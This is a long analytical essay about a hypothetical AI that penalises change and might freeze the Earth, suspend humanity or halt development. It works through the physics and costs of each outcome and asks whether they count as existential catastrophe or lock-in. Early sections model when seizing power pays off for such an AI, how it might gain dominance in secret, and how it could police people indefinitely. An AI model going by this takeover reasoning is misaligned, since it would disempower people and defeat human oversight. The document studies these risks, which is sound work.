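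His objection has less force against an AI whose main goal is stillness. Such an AI loses points for every process it fails to control, so control is almost its goal. The outcome would then depend on whether it had other values strong enough to restrain it. Thorstad uses the term *rapid swamping* for the case in which an agent values its goal so highly that achieving it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. A penalty that adds up over every feature and every moment could swamp other values in this way, unless the designer capped the total at a low figure.

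Taking power would itself cause a great deal of change. The AI would need factories, machines and probably weapons, and it would lose points for the upheaval. Suppose that seizing control takes T steps and adds c points of penalty at each of them, and that afterwards the AI saves s points at every step forever. With a discount factor γ, the plan is worthwhile only if

γᵀs > (1 − γᵀ)c.

If each step is a day, the takeover lasts 1,000 days and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the takeover is worthwhile only if it later reduces the daily penalty by about 23,000 times the amount it added each day while under way. If γ is 0.9999, a reduction of about a tenth of that amount is enough. An AI that cares mainly about the next few months therefore has little reason to conquer the world to keep it still. The designer can choose γ in the formula, but a trained system may not end up equally patient.

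The AI would also have to act without much support. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed argument that an AI-run institution could last for an extremely long time. It starts from an institution that already has "uncontested military and economic dominance", perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up. It is hard to imagine them agreeing to a physical freeze, so an AI that wanted one would have to gain this dominance in secret or against nearly everyone. But a freeze that only halted development could attract allies, such as rulers who want to stay in power or people who fear new technology.

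### Freezing the oceans

Nobody appears to have published a calculation for a worldwide freeze, but standard figures are enough for a rough one. The oceans have a mass of about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg. Each kilogram of water at its freezing point must lose 334 kJ to turn into ice, so the total is

1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 3.34 × 10⁵ J/kg ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁶ J.

The Earth radiates about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W into space and absorbs about the same amount from the Sun. If the AI blocked all sunlight and the planet kept radiating at its present rate, the oceans would take about 124 years to freeze, plus about eight years to cool to their freezing point first. The sunshade would need an area of at least 128 million square kilometres, nearly as large as all the land on Earth.

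The planet would not go on radiating at its present rate, however. Radiated heat falls with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a planet that radiates at 80% of its present temperature loses heat at only 41% of the present rate. Ice also insulates the water underneath it. The time for still water to freeze from the surface down to a depth D is roughly

t = ρLD² / (2kΔT)

where ρ is the density of ice, L is the heat released per kilogram as water freezes, k is the conductivity of ice, and ΔT is the difference in temperature between the top of the ice and the bottom. The average depth of the oceans is about 3,700 metres. With a difference of 200 degrees and the conductivity of ordinary ice, they would take about 150,000 years to freeze solid. Very cold ice conducts heat better, which might halve the time. To finish in anything like 124 years, the AI would have to keep bringing water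 up from below and spreading it over the ice.

People would die long before the deep ocean froze, because crops would fail soon after the sunlight stopped. An AI would need to freeze the deep ocean only if its measure of change counted ocean currents, and not if it covered only events on land.

### Motion that would remain

About 47 trillion watts of heat flows out of the Earth's interior, roughly half of it from radioactive decay. This is less than a two-thousandth of what the planet now receives from the Sun. Without sunlight, this internal heat would keep the surface at about 36 kelvins (−237 °C), cold enough for the nitrogen and oxygen in the air to freeze and fall as snow.

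Even then, matter would still move. The typical speed of thermal motion is proportional to the square root of absolute temperature, so cooling the surface from its present average of 288 kelvins to 36 would reduce that speed by less than a factor of three. The AI could use refrigeration to go lower, but no finite process reaches absolute zero, so it could not produce the block of ice at 0 K in Hobson's comment. Quantum mechanics also implies that atoms would retain some motion even at absolute zero.

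Rock deep in the Earth would keep moving too. The interior holds roughly 10³¹ J of heat. To remove it through the surface within a thousand years, the surface would have to radiate at about 1,800 kelvins, hotter than most lava. The AI could instead let the planet cool over billions of years, but it would still have to wait for the radioactive elements to decay, since cooling does not noticeably slow that process. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, and thorium-232 has a half-life of 14 billion.

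Yudkowsky's sentence concerned the whole universe. The Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so an AI that gave every particle equal weight would gain almost nothing by freezing the Earth, and would also have to act on the Sun. It could never reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see, because the expansion of space is carrying them away too fast.

These limits rule out perfect stillness, but the AI still has an incentive to choose the stillest outcome it can bring about. Motion it cannot prevent adds the same amount to the penalty whatever the AI does, so that motion does not affect its choice.

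### What the lighter forms of stasis would take

Suspension needs far less energy than a physical freeze. Cooling a person to the temperature of liquid nitrogen means removing about 45 million joules of heat. For eight billion people, the total is less than a billionth of the heat the oceans would have to lose. Biology is the harder problem. Clinics routinely freeze human embryos and thaw them years later, but nobody has revived a whole person from such temperatures. An AI would need medical techniques that do not yet exist and a way to get everyone into storage.

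Radiation would also limit how long people could stay suspended. Living cells repair most of the damage from natural background radiation, which amounts to about 2.4 millisieverts a year, but suspended cells could not. After roughly 2,000 years, a suspended person would have accumulated a dose that would probably kill someone today if received all at once. Shielding could block most of this radiation, but not the part from radioactive potassium in the body, which would reach the same total in about 20,000 years. The comparison is rough, because damage may build up differently in frozen tissue. Still, to keep people revivable for a million years, an AI would probably have to repair them from time to time or preserve them another way, such as in a detailed digital record.

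Halted development needs no new physics or medicine, but it requires watching people who are awake. Forethought considered having one AI watch each person constantly. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably compute at least as fast as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. One more decade at those rates would cut the cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year, and advanced AI might also make the world much richer.

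Forethought thinks that a dominant institution could manage with much less surveillance. To survive, it would mainly have to stop others from building dangerous weapons, forming a rival power or escaping into space. An AI that wanted to halt development would have to watch for more, because even a better pump invented in a garage would add to its penalty without threatening its rule. It could start halting development with existing tools, but would have to police it forever. A physical freeze is enormously hard to bring about, but nobody would be left to resist it afterwards.

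### How long an AI could keep it up

The three-step argument in *AGI and Lock-in* is about institutions that use artificial general intelligence to pursue a set of values. Each step applies differently to an AI that tries to preserve a particular state of the world.

The institution must first preserve a record of its goal. It could store this as digital data, or as a complete AI mind that it could start up and consult in difficult cases. Copying protects the record against errors. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the result is wrong only if at least two copies flip, which has a probability of about three in a million. With five copies, the probability is about one in 100 million. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a meteor strike could destroy every copy on one computer, so the institution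 would also keep copies in many parts of the world. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

An AI could protect its own software and its description of the baseline in the same way, but it could not keep spare copies of the world. If an earthquake destroys one of an institution's data centres, the institution can restore the data from another, but the AI would have no copy from which to restore a destroyed city. It would therefore have to prevent disasters that an institution could recover from. It also could not record the state of the world in full. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and a record of where each one belonged might need a memory as large as the Earth. The AI would have to work from a coarser description and would not notice changes too small to appear in it.

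In the second step, the institution must keep acting on its goal. Forethought expects that people could eventually build AI systems that reliably pursue a chosen goal, given enough time to test them and study their inner workings. A system's values might still drift as it learned new things. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset systems to an earlier version, have unchanged systems supervise the more experienced ones, and take a majority vote among copies that had seen the evidence in different orders. It could also keep its systems from encountering any idea that repeatedly caused trouble. As a last resort, it could halt philosophy, then technology, and finally all social change, so that no new dilemmas arose.

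This last resort is already the goal of the AI in a stasis scenario. Once the world was still, the AI would have little left to learn, and so few occasions for its goal to drift. The risk of drift would be greater before then, because the AI would need a lot of new science to bring about a physical freeze or a suspension, and a discovery about the nature of matter might alter what it counted as a change. Forethought's reasons for expecting reliable AI apply only in part, because they assume that people build the system carefully to serve their own ends. An AI that had seized power would have to rely on copies of itself or find a way to make any successors it designed reliable. Forethought does not examine whether institutions could be stable after an AI takeover.

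The third step is to prevent disruption. Forethought cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The case for stability over millions of years therefore depends on an AI civilisation being sturdier than a human one. Forethought argues that it would be. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people worldwide mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that plants need, while machines could run on nuclear power. The machines could probably also detect and deflect asteroids.

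People could threaten the institution too. Governments have fallen to foreign armies, coups and revolutions, or have changed course after a leader died or a new technology favoured different values. Forethought thinks that loyal AI systems could guard against most of this, because they would not age and would far outnumber any opponents. After a physical freeze, or in a suspension that included everyone, there would be no opponents. Under halted development, people could still organise, and new generations would have to accept or endure rules they had no part in making.

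Forethought is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long while completely stagnant. It thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no alien civilisation intervenes. It is less sure of the second step than of the other two, because nobody can show that they have identified every way values might drift. These claims are all about what someone could build, and Forethought does not predict that anyone will build it.

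### What could end a freeze

The objective might contain an end date. If the designers told the AI to count changes for only a hundred years, it would have no reason to maintain the freeze after that. The end of a physical freeze would make no difference to anyone, since nobody would be alive. Suspended people would not necessarily fare better, because the AI would also have no reason to wake them, and they might stay in storage until the equipment failed.

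The AI cannot become completely still either. It has to watch for disturbances, power its machines and replace parts as they wear out, and each of these changes something. If it shut itself down to avoid those changes, the sunshade would drift out of position and the ice would eventually melt. It would probably keep a small part of itself running, perhaps on heat from the Earth's interior, since it could not stop that heat from flowing.

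The Sun sets a later limit because it is slowly growing brighter. Forethought says all plants, animals and other complex life on Earth are predicted to die out in one to two billion years. A sunshade could protect a frozen or suspended world from the brightening, but in seven to eight billion years the Sun is expected to swell and consume the Earth. An institution that guards a set of values could leave with them long before then, whereas an AI that guards the state of the Earth would have to move the planet, alter the Sun or lose what it was guarding. If it had given up technological development to keep things unchanged, it might not be able to move the planet or alter the Sun. Forethought notes the same problem for any institution that halts progress too early.

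Forethought names alien civilisations as the most likely thing to end a society that could otherwise last for billions of years, because the aliens might already be more powerful at first contact. According to the models it cites, this contact is probably billions of years away. A frozen planet might be less able to defend itself than a civilisation that had kept developing and spread to other stars.

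### How likely the scenario is

No published work appears to give a probability for the stasis scenario. Multiplying separate guesses for each condition would be misleading, because the conditions are closely linked. An AI that could defeat every government could probably also work out how to suspend people and maintain the equipment, so most of the uncertainty is about whether any powerful AI will have a goal that penalises change and whether it could take control.

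A physical freeze of the whole Earth seems very unlikely, because the AI's objective would have to penalise the motion of matter itself, and researchers have known since at least 2016 that such a penalty leads to absurd results. Suspension requires a more specific goal, one that values living things intact but not active. Halted development is the least unlikely of the three. Several different objectives could lead to it, including forecasting accurately and preventing accidents, and an AI could begin with tools that governments already use.

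Forethought points out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. This doesn't by itself make a freeze likely, because a frozen world is only one of many such states. If the yearly chance is one in 100,000 for a freeze and one in 1,000 for some other permanent outcome, the probability that the world ends up frozen is only about 1%, however long the wait.

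## Whether a frozen world is an existential catastrophe

Philosophers call an event an existential catastrophe if it ruins humanity's whole future, even if people survive it. A permanent physical freeze meets all the main definitions, because it would kill everyone and leave nobody to recover. Suspension and halted development are less clear cases, because nobody has to die in either. No published work appears to apply these definitions to a world frozen by an AI, so the verdicts below are inferences from their wording.

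### What the definitions require

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the idea of an existential risk, defined as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of Bostrom's categories is the *crunch*, in which human life continues but can never develop into the far more capable civilisation he calls posthuman. In one example, which is very close to halted development, a religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, stops technological progress, and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolts. He thought crunches were much less likely than sudden extinction.

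Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) used four new categories. They depend on *technological maturity*, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature come close to the highest feasible level.

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
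- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that permanently rules out most of the value it could have achieved.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Permanent stagnation has three forms. In unrecovered collapse, a civilisation never rebuilds the technology it has lost. In recurrent collapse, it keeps rebuilding and collapsing again. In plateauing, progress levels off far below technological maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks new technology.

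In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord used a shorter definition of existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He divides such catastrophes into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an irreversible dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form "with little or no value".

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The expected value of the future is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

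Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, develops this approach. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

Here V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. The left side is the expected value that C destroys. The expression in square brackets is the value of humanity's future compared with having no future. Greaves suggests setting α at 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

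She also considers a definition that covers only the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She finds it too narrow, because it leaves out disasters that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

The table applies these definitions to a freeze that covers the whole Earth and never ends.

| Definition | Physical freeze | Suspension | Halted development |
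|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | Yes, unless the AI itself is sentient: no other intelligent, sentient life remains | No: people still exist | No: people go on living and having children |
| Bostrom (2002) | Yes: it wipes out humanity | Yes: people can never develop further | Yes: it stops progress for good, as in his example |
| Bostrom (2013) | Yes: the category depends on whether the AI counts as part of humanity | Yes: humanity stagnates, or the AI reaches maturity and wastes it | Yes if nobody reaches maturity; otherwise only if most possible value is lost |
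| Ord | Yes: no humans remain | Yes: no working civilisation remains | Unclear: it depends on how much potential lies beyond today's level |
| Expected value | Yes: it destroys about as much value as extinction | Yes: suspended people can do almost nothing of value | Depends on how much better the future would probably have been |

A physical freeze could be more final than human extinction, because nothing could evolve on a frozen Earth. Bostrom notes that if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve while the Earth remained habitable, though this is far from certain. He also mentions, but does not explore, a class of risks with "cosmic scope", which would destroy the potential for intelligent life in every part of the universe that events on Earth could affect. Yudkowsky's example of freezing all matter in the universe belongs in this class.

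### Whether the AI counts as humanity

Oddly, under Bostrom's later categories, an AI that causes an existential catastrophe could itself count as part of humanity if people built it and it can develop science and technology. He defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life of any species, because he sees no reason why what people value should depend on biological species. He also considers a superintelligent machine civilisation already technologically mature if it could quickly invent the relevant technologies, even if it never does.

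After a physical freeze, then, "humanity" might consist of the AI alone. The freeze would then count as a flawed realisation rather than extinction, even though every human being would be dead. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which unconscious machines replace biological minds and build a wealthy civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Greaves avoids this classification by requiring sentience, so her definition would count a physical freeze as extinction if the AI had no feelings.

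Whether halted development counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on which category it falls under. Suppose that in two worlds people live the same lives at today's level of technology forever, but a human government blocks new inventions in one and a superintelligent AI blocks them in the other. The first world is a case of plateauing and counts as an existential catastrophe simply because humanity never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom says that extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive categories, so nobody has to judge how good life in that world is. In the second world, the AI has arguably brought "humanity" to maturity, so that world counts only if it is "dismally" flawed, meaning that it achieves only a small part of the possible value. Deciding that requires a value judgement. An expected-value definition would treat the two worlds alike if they had the same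 prospects.

### When nobody has died but nothing can happen

If an AI permanently suspended humanity, nobody would have died, but people would never resume their lives. A definition of existential catastrophe based on extinction would not cover this loss.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, prevents any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts and kills everyone. They argue that the existential catastrophe happened before the eruption, when the regime took control and humanity lost any chance of a better future. Similarly, suppose an AI suspends everyone and its equipment fails 5,000 years later. If nobody was ever going to wake them, humanity had already lost its future when the suspension began.

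It is unclear from Bostrom's categories whether suspended people have survived. If they have, humanity has stagnated, and if they haven't, it is extinct. Both are existential catastrophes, so a frozen world is one in either case.

The case is harder if the bodies are intact and revival is physically possible, but nobody is left to carry it out. Whether humanity still has potential then depends on what "potential" means, and Greaves considers three readings.

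On the first reading, potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. Suspension would then destroy very little potential, because the suspended people could in principle wake up and have a wonderful future. Greaves rejects this reading because almost nothing is strictly impossible. Even extinction would leave humanity's potential intact, because a random quantum fluctuation could restore humanity atom for atom.

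On the second reading, potential is expected value, so the loss depends on how likely it is that someone will revive the suspended people. If the AI has no reason to revive them and nobody else can, humanity has lost nearly all its potential.

The third reading also uses expected value, but assumes that humanity follows the best possible course of action. This changes nothing for suspended people, since they can't act, but it could change the verdict on halted development. Suppose several million people could overthrow the AI by carrying out a difficult plan, but will almost certainly never try. On this reading, humanity has lost little, because the best course would free it. Greaves rejects the reading because it excludes many of the scenarios that people worry about, including disasters that are dangerous because nobody expects humanity to respond in the best way. She favours the second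 reading.

### Life at today's level forever

Many people could still live in a world where development had halted. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that if the Earth supported a billion people for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ people could live lives of normal length. If the population stayed at today's level of about eight billion, people would live a total of 8 × 10¹⁸ years over the same period.

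But Bostrom also estimated that biological humans who settled the reachable universe could live at least 10³⁴ years in total. A civilisation confined to Earth would have less than one part in 10¹⁵ of that total. Even if humanity had only a 1% chance of settling the universe, halting development would still destroy almost all the expected value, provided a year of life is worth about the same wherever and whenever someone lives it.

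If the comparison includes only life on Earth, the loss is much smaller. Suppose the population would be the same either way, but without the AI, lives would on average become *k* times as good as they are now. Halting development then destroys 1 − 1/*k* of the value of the future. This is an existential catastrophe if *k* is more than 2 with α at 50%, or more than 10 with α at 90%.

Halting development might also prevent some disasters. Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10% to 20%. Suppose the ordinary future has a 20% chance of ending in early extinction and the AI would remove this risk. The expected value of the ordinary future then falls to 0.8k, and the two thresholds for k rise to 2.5 and 12.5. Someone who expects only modest improvements in human life and leaves out space settlement could therefore accept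 the expected-value definition and still deny that halted development is an existential catastrophe.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes avoiding futures with roughly zero value, such as those after human extinction, from improving futures in which people survive. A comfortable but unchanging world has far more than zero value but could still fall far short of what was possible. On this view, halting development could be a grave loss even if it were not a catastrophe.

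Bostrom gives a further reason to count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He compares humanity with a rocket in mid-air. If the rocket reduced its thrust until it just hovered, it would stay up for longer but crash when the fuel ran out. To stay up for good, it has to burn fuel faster for a while and escape the Earth's gravity. Similarly, people who never developed beyond today's technology would probably be unable to leave when the brightening Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that protected them from the Sun would remove this danger, though not the other losses.

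### A freeze that might end

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions are awkward when a freeze has some chance of ending. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. It would be strange to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as if escape were impossible. But if humanity escapes and recovers, the loss was not permanent. They conclude that potential "isn't binary" and that a definition should account for how much of it an event destroys.

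Suppose an AI suspends everyone. Its designers had told it to wake them after a thousand years, but the instruction has only a 20% chance of working. If people do wake, some of their machines and records will have decayed, so their future will be worth 90% of what it was worth before. If they don't wake, it is worth nothing. The expected value that remains is

0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

or 18% of the original amount. The suspension has destroyed the other 82%, which makes it an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. For it to pass the 90% threshold, the chance of waking would have to be below about 11%. For the 50% threshold, it would have to be below about 56%.

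Now suppose that after 300 years a fault erases the instruction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count this as a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys the remaining 18% of the original expected value. If the instruction works, the expected value rises from 18% to 90% of the original amount. They call a large gain of this kind an *existential eucatastrophe*, adapting a word J. R. R. Tolkien coined for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The suspension would still have been a catastrophe when it began, even though everyone eventually woke up.

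Greaves considers an alternative definition based on what actually happens, under which the suspension is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of the future's value. At the start, nobody could be certain whether it was one, but the chance would be about 80%. She thinks this is a reasonable way to use the term but notes a strange consequence. If someone helped a stranger cross the road and this led, through an unforeseeable chain of events, to a permanent dictatorship a century later, helping the stranger would count as an existential catastrophe.

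A definition based on expected value has to specify whose probabilities it uses. It can't depend on people changing their minds after the event, because people who are suspended or dead can't do so. Greaves also describes a dictatorship that has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, while most people still hope to be free within their lifetimes. An AI that halted development could put people in the same position. If they discovered they could never remove it, they would become much more pessimistic, but the discovery would not make their future worse.

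The simplest way to calculate E(V given C) treats the discovery as new evidence. Since that evidence points to a terrible future, this method wrongly classifies the discovery as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers *counterfactual imaging*, which counts only what an event would cause. With this method, the catastrophe occurs when the AI makes itself impossible to remove.

### Long delays and permanent losses

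A suspension that is certain to end only delays the future. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that preventing permanent losses matters far more than avoiding delays. By his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He repeats the point in the 2013 paper, where he calls a delay of even several million years "brief" next to the length of the future.

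If humanity's future is limited to the billion years for which the Earth might remain habitable, an AI that suspended everyone for a million years and then reliably woke them would take away 0.1% of that time. The suspension would last about five times as long as the 200,000 years or so that humans had existed before it. By comparison, a suspension with a 1% chance of never ending means an expected loss of 1% of the future, or ten million years, even if it would otherwise last only a week. An early delay would probably matter even less for a civilisation that spread through space. Bostrom expects such a civilisation to take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use.

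The length of a suspension can therefore be a poor guide to how much it destroys. Suppose that each year a suspension has a one in 1,000 chance of ending safely and a one in 10,000 chance of ending in an equipment failure that kills everyone. People have about a 91% chance of waking. Swapping the two yearly chances lowers this to about 9%. Both suspensions last about 900 years on average, but only the second destroys most of the future's value.

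This reasoning assumes that a life in the distant future matters as much as a life today. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom considers a narrower view, on which a good future must include as many of the people alive now as possible. An eighty-year delay would then be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now alive would die before the better world arrived. He makes an exception for people preserved by cryonics, which freezes bodies in the hope of reviving them later.

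Suspension would amount to successful cryonics for the whole world, although nobody would have chosen it. On the narrower view, people now alive would lose very little if they were suspended for eighty years and then safely revived, but if they stayed awake while development halted for eighty years, most of them would lose their only chance of seeing the better world. Bostrom did not try to settle whether people now alive should have this special weight.

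### Whether "potential" is too vague

The philosopher Kritika Maheshwari questions the idea of potential in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book. If humanity's potential is the set of all futures still open to it, it includes futures full of war, genocide and suffering. Extinction would then be bad partly because it prevented those futures, which is absurd. The same objection applies to a freeze. She thinks this is easy to fix, either by counting only good futures or by defining the loss as that of a good long-term future. A definition based on expected value also avoids the problem, because preventing atrocities would count in favour of a freeze.

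She also asks a harder question: how would anyone know when humanity had fulfilled its potential, or that it hadn't done so already? She draws on the philosopher James Lenman, who doubts that human history has a goal. Today could be humanity's childhood or its old age, depending on whether humanity lasts another million years or ends tomorrow. Someone who shared these doubts could say that a civilisation with decent lives for everyone has nothing left that it must achieve, so halting its development would not cut anything short.

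Maheshwari suggests that Ord might reply that humanity does have a goal, which is to achieve its full potential. But this assumes there is such a goal, which Lenman doubts. Bostrom's answer is better because it doesn't depend on knowing the goal. He argues that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they have reason to preserve and improve their ability to find out and to act on what they learn. Halting development would lock in today's mistakes along with today's achievements. This is a strong reason to think that halting development would lose some of the future's value, but it does not show that it would lose most of it.

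One could avoid judgements of value by asking only whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity. That test would count an unchanging society as an existential catastrophe however good its members' lives were. Bostrom can accept this because he does not define existential catastrophes as bad, and one might even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Greaves considers whether a purely descriptive definition might be easier to use in scientific settings that discourage value judgements, and whether it might help when people disagree about values. She is not convinced that either is a good enough reason to adopt one.

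How much must be lost is also vague. Ord deliberately sets no exact threshold, though he says "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains" after any existential catastrophe. In a forum discussion, *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, one participant guessed that most people have in mind a loss of at least 90%. Another found it odd not to count a loss of 40%.

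Bostrom compares the concept with democracy. People can disagree about whether a particular country is a democracy and still know that a jar of pebbles isn't one. A physical freeze and a suspension with no realistic chance of release are similarly clear cases, because they destroy nearly all of the future's expected value and so pass any threshold. Halted development and a suspension that might end are disputed cases. The suspension with a 20% chance of release destroys 82% of that value, whichever threshold people choose.

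## Whether a freeze is a lock-in, and how it compares with other permanent outcomes

Writers on the long-term future use *lock-in* for a state of affairs that has become fixed for a very long time. A frozen world seems an obvious example, although most of these writers are concerned with values or governments, and a physical freeze would leave nobody to hold values or live under a government. None of the main definitions was written with a freeze in mind, so applying them to one takes some inference.

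### Definitions of lock-in

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the long-term future as becoming locked in at a particular time if there was real uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random.

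Suppose this observer thinks that democracy, dictatorship and rule by AI each have a one-third chance of prevailing in the long run. One country then builds an army of loyal robots, and the observer raises their estimate for dictatorship to 98%. The form of government is now locked in, even if the dictator doesn't take over for another decade and nobody else has noticed.

Finnveden and his co-authors also define *global value lock-in*. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to adopt any others. To count as lock-in, this must last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

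Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this wording because it requires deciding who must be unable to make the change. People could not end a freeze, for example, but the AI could do so at any time by letting the sunlight back in. Under a definition based on probability, the AI's ability to end the freeze doesn't matter, because it almost certainly won't do so.

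The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea to a wider audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares society with molten glass, which may set in a beautiful or deformed shape, or shatter (quoted at the start of Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022). His main concern was *value lock-in*. *What is lock-in?*, a survey by the group Formation Research, summarises this as a single ideology or value system taking control of some or all of the world and persisting for an extremely long time.

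MacAskill now thinks "lock-in" is an awkward term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that it suggests a state nobody can escape, but he also worries about rulers who could change society but never will. The term also fits badly when the details keep changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country had won could still make the future better or worse.

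He prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*, which applies to an event if it could easily have gone another way, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and those effects predictably change the expected value of the future.

Formation Research's definition is much broader and covers any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time. The Pyramids of Giza qualify, even though some grains of sand have moved, because the definition allows for small changes. Formation Research calls such cases "neutral" and worries only about lock-ins that are harmful, oppressive, persistent or widespread.

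### What stays fixed in a frozen world

If an AI froze the Earth and then broke down, only a physical state would remain, as with the pyramids. A meteorite might then leave a crater that nobody filled. If the AI were still running, there would also be a fixed rule for guarding that state, so the AI would fill the crater.

Some AIs could change the state of the world without changing their goal. For example, an AI whose goal is accurate forecasts could replace a world of ice with one where it rains at noon every day, because both are predictable. An AI with a starting-state baseline, however, has to preserve one particular state. If its designers switched it on during an epidemic, it would have a reason to keep the number of infected people constant.

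It is less clear whether a freeze fixes any values. The AI's objective is similar to a person's values in that it determines what the AI does with its power. *What is lock-in?* reports an earlier definition by Riedel, under which values are locked in if a single AI holds them, makes the highest-level decisions in the world, and never changes them. On this definition, even a preference for a low deviation score could be a locked-in value.

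But if the AI shut itself down once everything was frozen, there would be no powerful actors left. It would be trivially true that they all shared the same values, because there would be none to disagree. Finnveden and his co-authors say that permanent value lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, so here it would end as soon as it began, although the freeze might last for millions of years.

Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* defines lock-in as key facts about society, such as who is in power or which ideologies dominate, becoming fixed indefinitely. Only some freezes would have a ruler. An AI that halted development would be a ruler in the ordinary sense, because people would have to obey it. In a suspension, it would be more like a warehouse keeper, and after a physical freeze it would have no subjects.

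### Whether the term fits

The best reason to call a physical freeze a lock-in is that Finnveden and his co-authors count human extinction as a lock-in event, so their general definition doesn't require anyone to hold values or live under a government afterwards. A freeze also removes more uncertainty than human extinction does, because it would stop all other life from evolving too.

One objection is that a definition this broad groups different problems together. Much of the practical advice about value lock-in concerns the variety of views in society. MacAskill wants political experiments, free speech and time for moral reflection, so that no single ideology wins too early. These measures would do little to stop an AI with a badly chosen baseline, which could freeze a world with many ideologies as easily as a world with one. Preventing a freeze requires correcting the AI's objective or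 keeping the AI from gaining power. Calling the problem "value lock-in" could lead engineers to the wrong remedy.

This is a good reason to avoid the narrower term, but not the general one. People prevent extinction by pandemic and by asteroid in different ways, but both count as extinction. A permanent freeze is best described as a lock-in of the world's physical state. It can also be a value lock-in if the AI keeps people from changing their values, or if its own objective counts as a value.

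A suspension that is certain to end may not be a lock-in. If an AI stored everyone safely for a million years and then woke them, they could still build any society that had been open to them before, so the suspension would have settled little about how the future turned out. On Formation Research's definition, though, the suspension would count as a lock-in, since a million years is far longer than the pyramids have stood.

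### Nine permanent or near-permanent outcomes

The table compares the three grades of stasis with six other outcomes. The entries are simplified, and some outcomes could occur together. In the paperclip case, a standard example in AI safety, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips.

| Outcome | What is fixed | Who is alive | How it could end | What remains possible |
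|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical freeze | The state of matter, and the AI's rule for guarding it | Nobody | The AI fails, its objective expires, or aliens intervene | Almost nothing on Earth |
| Suspension | The condition of living things, and the AI's rule | Everyone, but inactive | Someone wakes them, or the equipment fails | Full recovery if they wake |
| Halted development | Technology, institutions or values | People | The AI fails or people overthrow it | Ordinary life without progress |
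| Human extinction | The absence of humans | Perhaps other species | Humans do not return | A new civilisation built by another species or by aliens |
| Paperclip universe | The AI's goal and, in the end, the use of all reachable matter | Nobody | Aliens stop the AI | Almost nothing within its reach |
| Technological plateau | The level of technology | People | A breakthrough or a collapse | Changes in politics, art and values |
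| Stable totalitarianism | The regime and its ideology | People, under tight control | Revolt, a change of leader or outside rivals | Whatever the regime permits |
| Locked-in values | The goals of the powerful | People, AIs or both | Values drift, or aliens intervene | Any change that serves those goals |
| Gradual disempowerment | People's lack of influence | People, though perhaps not forever | AI-run systems fail or return control | Rapid change that people do not direct |

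### Extinction and the paperclip universe

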